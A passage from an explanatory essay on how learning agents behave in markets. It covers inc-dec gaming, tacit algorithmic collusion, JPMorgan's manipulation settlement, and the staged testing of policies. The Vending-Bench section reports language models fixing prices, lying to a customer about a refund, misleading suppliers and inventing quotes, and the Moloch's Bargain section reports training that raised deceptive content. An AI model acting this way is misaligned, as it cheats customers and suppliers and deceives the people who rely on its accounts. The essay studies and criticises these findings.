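Customers have already paid 5,000 euros in the day-ahead market, so the electricity costs 11,000 euros in all. It would have cost 5,000 if the northern plant had stayed off.

Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, points out that a producer can do this without market power, by taking both prices as given. A producer large enough to push down the buy-back price earns more. Besides raising costs, the strategy leaves the operator with more to correct shortly before delivery, when fewer plants can still respond, which may raise the risk of blackouts. Over the years, the extra profit encourages companies to build plants where the grid cannot use them.

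A learning agent may miss the tactic if it improves by small steps. If the line in the example still has room for 50 megawatt-hours, the plant has to generate the first 50 it sells, at a loss of 10 euros each, and can buy back only the rest.

| Sold day-ahead, MWh | Generated, MWh | Bought back, MWh | Profit, euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | −250 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | −500 |
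| 75 | 50 | 25 | 250 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |

An agent that starts from honest bidding and tries slightly larger offers only loses money, so training pushes it back towards honest bids. Zobernig, Tolstrup and colleagues, in *Model design for the analysis of market-based redispatch*, ran into this problem when they used a standard algorithm. The agent sometimes failed to find inc-dec gaming at all and earned less than a simple rule that offered all available power at cost. To address this, they trained the agent's behaviour in each market separately, while still rewarding the combined profit.

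In a conference talk with the same title, Zobernig (2023) showed that the bids of a learning agent with a local monopoly depended on how the operator paid for redispatch. When the operator paid only regulated costs, the agent sold as much as it could in the day-ahead market. When the agent could name its price for redispatch, it offered less power in the day-ahead market, at a higher price. This increased the congestion, and most of the agent's profit then came from redispatch.

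The clearest evidence that agents can learn the tactic comes from *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues, 2025), which compared an agent with a conventional mathematical model that calculates equilibrium bids in a two-market system. When both had the same choices, the agent earned 99.8 per cent of the model's profit, mostly through inc-dec gaming.

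The agent did much worse when the researchers added two markets for the reserves that keep supply and demand in balance. Trained on all four markets at once, it settled on a compromise that exploited none of them well. Its profits rose considerably when they trained it in stages, starting with the reserve markets, then redispatch, and finally all four. The agent found the tactic itself, but people who already understood the markets had chosen the order of its training.

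### Tacit collusion and the price war

The discussion so far has assumed that only one company is learning. When several learn at once, they may raise prices together, even though each treats the others as rivals. Keeping prices high without any agreement or communication is called tacit collusion, and it is hard to prosecute because competition law usually targets explicit agreements.

The best-known demonstration is Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated companies sold similar products, and each used Q-learning to choose one of 15 prices in every period. Their programs saw only the prices that both had charged in the previous period. With $p_i$ for company $i$'s price, its sales were

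$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2 - p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2 - p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2 - p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

and it paid 1 for each unit it sold. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. If each company simply chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47. A single owner of both companies would charge about 1.93.

Calvano and colleagues placed the companies' average profit $\pi$ on a scale between those two cases:

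$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}} - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}$$

On a scale where full competition is 0 and monopoly is 1, the programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast they learned and how long they experimented.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival then cut its own price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and lowered the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average. Programs that gave very little weight to future profits, or had no memory of past prices, set prices much closer to the competitive level.

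If the price war is a punishment, the punishing program sacrifices profit in the short term to protect the high prices that follow. Suppose both companies normally charge 1.78, one of the most common outcomes. By the sales formula, each earns 0.323 per period. In the first period of the price war, the punishing program charged about 1.54 on average, and its rival charged slightly more. If both charge exactly 1.54, each earns 0.250, nearly a quarter less than if both had returned to 1.78 at once. Customers gain briefly from the war, but at 1.78 they pay 21 per cent more than they would under competition.

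### Collusion or market power in an electricity market

High prices alone do not prove collusion. If a full power line leaves a town with one usable plant, that plant can charge a high price whatever its rivals do. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to distinguish collusion from the effects of such congestion in a simulated market with four generators on a seven-bus grid. Each agent chose how steeply its asking price rose with its output. It saw its own sales and profit and the price at every bus, but not its rivals' bids.

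The agents trained in 18 settings, which combined three levels of demand, three levels of difference between the generators' costs, and a grid with or without line limits. Markups were generally modest without line limits and much larger with them, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

The researchers then tested three suspicious settings more closely, all with line limits. They forced one generator to bid for immediate profit and watched how the others responded. They also retrained the agents with almost no memory and almost no weight on later profits. Finally, they started from the learned bids and let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid, to see whether it would gain at first but end up worse off.

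| Setting | Did rivals punish the defector? | Did punishment disappear in short-sighted agents? | Did defectors gain at first and lose later? | Likely cause of high prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general | Collusion and market power |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Yes, but one of the three rivals hardly took part | Yes | Yes | Collusion and market power |
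| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | There was none to lose | No | Market power |

Market power appears in all three rows because the short-sighted agents kept bidding about as high as before. They stopped punishing defectors, but the full lines still let them charge high prices. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore describe the two low-demand settings only as consistent with collusion, which doesn't prove that collusion set the price. In the second row, the rival that stayed out may have left the punishing to the other two, since a price war is expensive for everyone who joins it.

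Two out of three is not an estimate of how often electricity markets would see collusion, because the researchers picked the settings that looked most promising, on a grid that earlier researchers had designed so that strong collusion could arise. Demand and costs never changed within a setting, which makes a rival's behaviour unusually easy to learn. The agents did not communicate when they bid, but during training the part of each program that evaluates bids could use joint information about the market, which competing companies would not normally share.

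### Trading programs that hold back

Speculators in financial markets share an interest in trading cautiously. A speculator who knows that a share is worth more than its price can profit by buying it, but heavy buying drives the price up and reveals the information. Several speculators with the same information would all earn more if each bought only a little. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced such speculators with reinforcement-learning programs in a simulated market. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent.

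Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms. When many investors largely ignored information and random trading caused little disturbance, the programs learned price-trigger strategies. If a price movement suggested that a rival was trading aggressively, the others traded aggressively too, which reduced everyone's profit much as a price war does. Under other conditions, the cause was a shared learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. After some bad luck with an aggressive strategy, a program stops trying it. If all the programs do this, they all become cautious, and none of them punishes the others.

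Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing. This is a reasonable point about language and may matter in court, especially for the learning error. But the economic loss remains, because prices carry less information and the programs' extra profit comes from the people who trade with them.

### How much of this would happen outside the simulation

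Critics doubt that such behaviour would appear in practice, partly because training takes so long. At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. The electricity agents trained for 100,000 market rounds, or more than 11 years of hourly auctions. According to *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), free experimentation would also cost real companies a lot in losses and missed profits.

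Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that speed was an open question, but noted that prices started to rise long before the programs settled. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a much faster algorithm, which chooses from a continuous range of prices and applies what it learns about one price to similar prices. It could reach collusive prices in about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly changes, which is still a long time for a company to wait. The rival's punishment made undercutting for one period unprofitable in only 36 per cent of the tests. In most of the others, undercutting was profitable, but the gain was typically only hundredths of a per cent.

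Companies could save time by training their pricing programs in a simulator before using them, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes research in which collusion broke down when policies moved from their training environment to the market. It also reports that Q-learning programs did not collude if they kept experimenting enough, and that there is little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices.

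More rivals weaken the effect but do not eliminate it. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit measure fell from 0.85 with two companies to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Letting a company enter and leave at random also brought the measure below 0.6, and undercutting was then profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Electricity markets often have few sellers in any one place, so competition protects them less than it would protect an online marketplace with hundreds of shops.

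A deeper objection is that the price war may not be a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the 2020 experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same pattern. Undercutting for one period led to a price war and was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. They then stopped the learning and ran tests the original study had not included.

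- They forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival cut its price, as if the first program had cheated.
- They calculated the best possible plan against each program's fixed rival, allowing for many price changes instead of one. It earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the program's own behaviour.
- They matched programs from different training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13.
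- They had each program play a rule that charged a high price until someone undercut it, and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it.

On this evidence, the two programs have jointly learned a path back to their usual prices, which they follow after almost any disturbance. Well-planned cheating would be profitable, but neither program tries it, because both have nearly stopped experimenting by the time prices settle. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis, distinguishing genuine collusion, which rests on punishment, from spurious collusion, in which programs fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

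If this reading is right, the price war still reduces both companies' profits but no longer deters a capable cheater. The same doubt applies to Frick's result, which also concerns undercutting for a single period. The electricity study has somewhat better evidence of punishment, because the response disappeared when agents lost their memory and their concern for later profits. However, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did not report forcing an agent to bid less competitively or pairing it with rivals from another training run, and those tests weakened the earlier interpretation most.

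The dispute matters more for the remedy than for the harm, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the high prices themselves were robust. If programs deter each other with threats, a regulator could look for the threats. If high prices depend on two particular programs having learned together, changing one of them should lower prices, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues matched programs from different runs and let them keep learning, the profit measure dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

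Spurious collusion can also last a long time. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) showed that in a class of pricing games, Q-learning programs without memory should eventually reach competitive prices if they explore enough. The time this takes grows extremely fast as the programs give more weight to future profits. Customers could therefore overpay for years before the programs correct the mistake.

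### Using learning agents to test market rules

An agent that finds a profitable flaw in a simulated market helps the market's operator. The German team that studied reactive power had this use in mind. A grid operator has a detailed model of its own grid, which most attackers lack, and can train agents on it before a new market opens. If the agents find a flaw, the operator can change the rules and train new agents to see whether the flaw is gone.

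Kell, Forshaw and McGough (2020), in *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies*, tested learning agents in a model of the 2018 British electricity market, with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. One company or a group of companies used a single learned bidding strategy, while the rest offered power at cost. Prices rose by about 25 per cent once the strategic bidders held more than about 11 per cent of capacity, and climbed steeply when they held more than about 35 per cent. A price cap of roughly twice the average market price greatly reduced the effect.

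These thresholds may differ in other countries, but a regulator can check a proposed merger between two generating companies against them. The groups in this study colluded because the researchers gave them a common strategy, so the results measure the damage from collusion but don't show that it would arise.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may have missed something. One of the two algorithms in the reactive-power experiment missed a tactic worth 323 per cent, and a standard algorithm sometimes missed inc-dec gaming, which traders have known about for decades. Zobernig and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2025 when they tested a rule that let the operator use its reserves for redispatch as well as balancing. The agent earned slightly less than under the old rules, and market prices hardly changed. The researchers thought the new rule had made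 the connection between bids and profits harder to learn. The lower profits might therefore reflect better rules or only a less effective search.

An operator can reduce this uncertainty by first testing the agent on a market with a known flaw, as Zobernig and colleagues did when they compared their agent with the two-market equilibrium. If the agent cannot find inc-dec gaming where it is known to be profitable, its failure to find a flaw in a new market is very weak evidence that the market has none.

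## Real markets and shops run by learning agents

The evidence that pricing programs weaken competition in practice is indirect, because nobody can rerun a real market without the learning program and companies seldom disclose what software sets their prices. Much of this evidence comes from German petrol stations.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there is no public record of which stations adopted it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from the prices. They took several measures of pricing behaviour that the software would probably change, such as how often a station changes its price, and searched each station's history for a structural break, a date after which the measure follows a clearly different pattern. They counted a station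 as an adopter if breaks in more than one measure fell within the same four weeks. About 30 per cent of stations met this test. Most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was arriving, which supports the method.

Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy the software in response to a new rival or as part of a plan to raise prices. The researchers therefore used an instrument, which is something that affects whether a station adopts the software but should not otherwise affect its profit. Their instrument was adoption by the headquarters of the station's brand. When a chain adopts the software, its stations tend to do so too, regardless of local conditions. This method would give a wrong answer if the same chains changed something else at the same time, such as their discounts.

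The main outcome was the margin, the difference between the retail and wholesale price. Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. This suggests that the software did more than estimate demand well, since better estimates should also have raised profits at stations without rivals.

In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues report that where two stations competed, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, drivers would pay about 2.2 cents more a litre, or about 90 cents more for a 40-litre tank.

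We would expect this pattern if the programs had learned to keep prices high together, as in the simulations. But the researchers saw only prices, so they can't show what the algorithms had learned, or even that they were learning at all. A simple hand-written rule that matches every price cut within minutes would also make cutting prices pointless. Two learning programs might keep prices high because they punish undercutting, or because they never discovered that it pays. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter account by two of the researchers, also discusses a software supplier acting as the hub of a cartel among its customers. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the code, or permission to force price changes on working stations and watch the response. Clark and Ershov conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition",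 which fits the evidence.

### JPMorgan and the California electricity market

The best evidence that companies exploit payment rules in electricity markets comes from human traders. In July 2013 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a settlement in which JPMorgan's energy-trading company paid 410 million dollars over its bidding in California and the Midwest. The case involved no learning agent, but it shows that tactics like those in the simulated markets can make money in a real one, and that a regulator can punish them.

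According to Troutman's *JPMorgan Settles FERC Manipulation Allegations for $410 Million* (2013), FERC alleged that JPMorgan ran several schemes between September 2010 and November 2012, including submitting negative bids in the day-ahead market, collecting high payments for changing a plant's output, and giving false information about generating units.

A negative bid is an offer to pay for the right to generate, which makes sense only if money comes from somewhere else. Suppose a plant costs 60 dollars per megawatt-hour to run and the market price is 40. An honest offer would leave it switched off. But suppose the market also guarantees that any plant it selects will recover its declared costs, and lets owners declare up to twice their real costs. The owner offers 100 megawatt-hours at −30 dollars, so the market selects the plant and pays it the market price of 40. The owner then receives

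$$100 \times 40 + (100 \times 120 - 100 \times 40) = 12{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

for electricity that cost 6,000 dollars to produce and that the operator could have bought elsewhere for 4,000. The numbers are invented, but the principle is the same as in the reactive-power experiment, where the operator's rules also made an unnecessary purchase profitable for the seller.

American Banker's *JPMorgan to Pay $410 Million in U.S. FERC Settlement* reports that the regulator's staff found California had overpaid by "tens of millions of dollars". The settlement consisted of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits, with nearly all of the returned profits going to California's electricity customers, according to ABF Journal. JPMorgan admitted the bidding practices but not that they broke the rule against manipulation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Approves Enforcement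 Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*. California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) credits the grid operator's own market monitoring with detecting the bids.

The penalty looks large, but it deters only if the chance of being caught is high enough. If the 125 million was JPMorgan's whole gain and $q$ is the chance of having to pay the 410 million, the expected profit in millions of dollars is

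$$125 - 410q$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is below about 30 per cent. A learning bidder might not account for the penalty at all. Fines come years after the bids, and a simulator that leaves them out would train a policy as if $q$ were zero. A company can add the fine to the reward, but then it has to estimate how likely the regulator is to notice, and the policy gains by making detection less likely.

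### A simulated vending business

Language models allow a closer comparison between simulated and real business, because Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, has put them in charge of both simulated and physical vending machines. These models learn from huge amounts of text and can now run a company through email and software tools. The electricity bidders learned their tactics through thousands of trial runs of the same market, whereas language models bring habits from earlier training, some of it reinforcement learning, and follow written instructions. They also write down much of their reasoning, so researchers can read why a model proposed a price.

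In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with 500 dollars and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. The model must pay 2 dollars a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or promise one product and deliver another, and unhappy customers may ask for refunds.

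The instructions make the final bank balance the only measure of success. Refunds therefore lower the score, and cheating a customer carries no penalty unless the complaint affects later income. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

| Model and date of report | Average balance when playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
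|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | $8,018 | Organised a cartel, misled suppliers, lied about a refund |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Joined some cartels; no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Started cartels, misled a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | $11,182 | Fixed prices, broke truces, invented suppliers' quotes |
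| GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 | $14,428 | Kept goods without paying; no collusion |
| Grok 4.7, September 2026 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments; no collusion |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, misstated agreed terms; no collusion |

Opus 4.6 set an earnings record at the time, well above the $5,478 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had earned. It did so partly by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. According to Claude World, the model's review of the year listed avoided refunds as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also wrote to one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from that company. The supplier cut its price by 40 per cent, but the model was also buying from competitors and placed only one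 more order there. In the arena, the same model recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing agreement.

The vending agents went beyond the tacit collusion seen in the pricing simulations. They made explicit proposals by email, which competition law forbids much more clearly. An investigator who could read those emails would also have far better evidence than anyone has about the German petrol stations.

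Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that models behave differently under the same rules. In five arena runs, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 always declined. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten with so few runs.

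Early in a run, Fable 5 rejected price-fixing in its written reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, it considered proposing price-fixing to a rival as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what is harmful, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation. Another possible explanation is that training covers outright fraud more thoroughly than bluffing in a negotiation.

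TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won an arena round in July with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 earned about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed price floors anyway. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Customers pay less when a price truce breaks, so a clearer case of harm is that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six arena runs.

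In late September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no price-fixing among the three models, an improvement on earlier results. Honesty had not improved, as all three models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four arena games and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each ended with about $8,000. At the time, the highest score for a model playing alone was $15,515, from GPT-6 Astra.

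Results are mixed on whether cheating raises profits. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before it and earned less. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its arena runs but finished behind both rivals, including GPT-5.5, which never joined one. These models also differ in how well they find suppliers and plan ahead, so a better test would run one model many times, with and without an instruction to deal honestly, and compare the balances.

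### Real shops

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money. It let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run such a business.

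In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the project used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, with better tools, including customer-tracking software. It also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic says that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The models still made legal errors and could still be manipulated, and The Decoder describes such agents as often too friendly to be good at business. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in a simulation and that an agent running a kiosk at The Wall Street Journal gave its money away.

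In these shops the owner lost money and the customers got bargains, whereas in the simulations the model protected its balance at the expense of suppliers and customers. This difference doesn't show that agents treat real customers better. Project Vend used 2025 models, while the cartels involved 2026 models, which are much better at running a business. The real customers were also mostly colleagues who enjoyed testing the shopkeeper, and a shop in an office lunchroom has no nearby competitor to fix prices with.

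The newer models also sometimes treat the simulation as a reason to behave worse. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model would pay the same refund to a real person, the simulated results exaggerate the danger. But the model would have to recognise which customers are real, and in assessing its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that models had treated real companies' systems as simulated despite evidence to the contrary.

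Andon Labs has continued with physical businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents decided what to stock, where to buy it and how much to charge, while staff did the physical work for a fee. The company later gave agents called Luna and Mona retail businesses to manage. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event to gain exposure. Sales figures alone can't show whether an agent treated suppliers and customers honestly. A trial that tested this would have to check the agent's messages against its orders and refunds.

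### Training a model to win over an audience

Comparing different vending agents cannot show whether training for success made any of them dishonest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests this more directly by comparing each model with itself before and after training. In the experiment, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news events.

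The model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or event. Another language model played 20 audience members, who each commented on both messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. In the other, which El and Zou call text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The model had instructions to stay truthful throughout. A third language model, GPT-4o, checked the resulting messages for false or harmful content.

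With text feedback, success and deception rose together. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models' messages equally.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
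| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In one sales example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a social media example, it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Across both training methods, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were for Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training with either method.

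El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The election figures come from different models, with the gain in votes from Llama and the increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen.

The percentages are also relative increases in rare behaviour. Llama produced only about three more misleading sales pitches in a test set of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much stronger evidence, since about 32 more contained disinformation.

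Simple selection can explain a moderate increase. Suppose a share $d$ of all drafts contain a false claim, and a false draft beats an honest one with probability $w$. If the model writes two drafts and learns from the winner, the share of false drafts among the winners is

$$d' = d^2 + 2d(1-d)w$$

With $d$ at 2 per cent and $w$ at 60 per cent, this gives about 2.4 per cent. The increase doesn't require anyone to prefer lies as such, only that false claims make a message slightly more appealing. However, this process can at most double a rare behaviour in one round, even if false drafts always win. Qwen's social media disinformation more than doubled under both methods, so the training probably strengthened something broader, such as a tendency to add dramatic detail.

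El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, and they chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). The simulated audience's figure was nearly the same, at 55.9 per cent, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to humans. The participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and the test did not check whether false claims persuaded them.

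A company that trains a sales model on purchases would be running a larger version of this experiment. Its customers might eventually respond to false claims with returns, complaints or lawsuits, which the company could include in the reward. The simulated audience could not respond after choosing a message.

### What regulators say about trading agents

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned of a similar problem with higher stakes. Trading models might learn that "stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make those events more likely, Gizmodo reports. The committee's report also describes models exploiting other firms' weaknesses in ways that set off or amplify large price moves, according to *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, a news story archived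 by News Sniffer.

The committee was describing a possibility, and the coverage cites no case of a trading model doing this. The simulated reactive-power market makes the mechanism plausible, since agents there learned to create the shortage that their owner was paid to relieve. A trading firm faces more obstacles. Its model has to trade in large enough volumes to move prices, and the firm may lose more in a crisis than it gains. Other traders can also change their behaviour when they notice what is happening, which the operator's software in the simulation could not do.

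In mid-2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum in Portugal that trading firms were using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly, according to Computer Weekly. Agents that respond in similar ways to the same events could make a crisis worse, especially if their objectives drift from what their owners or regulators intended. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Breeden also said "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and doubted that firms could rely on a person to approve every action. The International Monetary Fund had earlier said that more automated trading could make markets faster and more volatile, according to the newsletter readprocessor.

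Agents can amplify a crisis without any of them seeking one. Suppose ten funds each decide to sell heavily on one day in 20. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell on the same day is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

or practically zero. If all ten use the same model and the same data, it happens on one day in 20. Real funds fall somewhere in between, because they already watch the same news but have different clients and limits.

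In April 2026, Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the Bank would test whether AI agents herd in this way during market stress, and was working with authorities in other countries on how such agents might affect trading (Insurance Journal, 2026). Testing for herding requires exposing agents to the same shock and recording how similarly they respond. Testing whether an agent would help cause the shock also requires rewarding it for profit and letting its trades move the simulated prices.

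## How such systems are tested before and during use

After testing in simulation, even one in which an agent's trades move prices, engineers usually take a learned policy through several more stages before it runs a real system. Each stage is more realistic than the last, and failure has more serious consequences.

For the early stages, operators can follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC and seven other government agencies. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies recommend quick, rough tests on test equipment, then more realistic tests off the live system, and only then further testing in production. The realistic tests can include hardware in the loop, in which engineers connect real control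 devices to a simulated plant. The later stages in this table follow common practice, including Google's move from AI that gave advice on its cooling to AI that controlled the cooling directly.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The policy runs in a standard simulator such as Grid2Op | Whether it can do the task, and whether it beats simple rules | Anything the simulator omits |
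| Replay | The policy faces recorded demand, weather or orders | How it copes with conditions that really occurred | How people and rivals would have responded to its actions |
| Detailed model or hardware in the loop | The policy runs a finer simulation, or real devices attached to one | Problems with delays, devices and communication | Errors in the model of the plant |
| Shadow mode | The policy receives live data, and engineers record its choices without acting on them | Whether real data confuse it, and how often it disagrees with staff | What its choices would have led to |
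| Advice | Staff accept or reject its suggestions | Whether staff understand it, and what they reject | What the rejected suggestions would have done |
| Limited control | The policy runs one site, region or setting within narrow limits | Its measured effect on costs and on each group of people | Rare failures and slow changes |
| Wider control | The policy runs most or all of the system | Drift, and some less common failures | Failures too rare to appear in the record |

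### What old records can show

Replay works well when the policy's actions would not have changed the record. Alibaba can replay past demand because the amount of stock in a warehouse has little effect on how many people want a product. Recorded prices from an electricity auction are much less useful, because the policy's bids would have changed how rivals bid.

Off-policy evaluation uses the records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would have performed. The standard method gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Let $b(a|s)$ be the probability that the old policy chose action $a$ in situation $s$, let $\pi(a|s)$ be the same for the new policy, and let $G_i$ be the total reward in episode $i$. With $n$ episodes, the estimate is

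$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{b(a_t|s_t)}$$

Suppose a dispatcher sent out 900 of 1,000 parcels at once and held back 100, choosing at random. Of the parcels sent at once, 720 arrived on time (80 per cent), and of those held back, 95 did (95 per cent). A new policy would hold back half of all parcels. Each held parcel then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The estimated share on time is

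$$\frac{95 \times 5 + 720 \times 0.556}{1{,}000} \approx 87.5 \text{ per cent}$$

Real dispatchers don't choose at random. If the dispatcher mostly held back parcels for customers the dispatcher knew were out, those parcels did well because of that knowledge, and a policy without it would do worse than estimated.

Long sequences are harder still, because the weights multiply. A grid policy that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If a new policy never randomises and the old controllers matched its choices 95 per cent of the time, a recorded day counts only if all 288 choices match, which happens about once in 2.6 million days. The method also can't evaluate an action that the old policy never took. Off-policy evaluation needs records like those DoorDash collected for training, on days when it chose weights at random.

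### Shadow mode and advice

Shadow mode doesn't test how a policy handles the results of its own choices. Suppose the policy would split a substation at 6:00, but the staff leave it whole. At 6:05 the policy receives data from the grid with the substation still whole and chooses its next action for that grid. After a month, engineers have thousands of separate choices but few sequences that show what the policy would do if it controlled the grid. In the 2020 contest, the winner's moves that were hardest to follow came in sequences of three to five changes. Shadow mode also can't show how a policy responds to an override, because the policy's choices are never carried out.

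Once staff act on a policy's suggestions, engineers can see results only for the suggestions that staff accepted. If staff approve 99 per cent of them, the advice may be excellent, or nobody may be checking it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can reduce attention and erode the manual skills that staff need when the system fails. A control room could test whether staff are checking suggestions by running simulator exercises that include a few that would overload a line. If staff approve most of those too, their approval adds little safety.

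### Alternating the old policy and the new one

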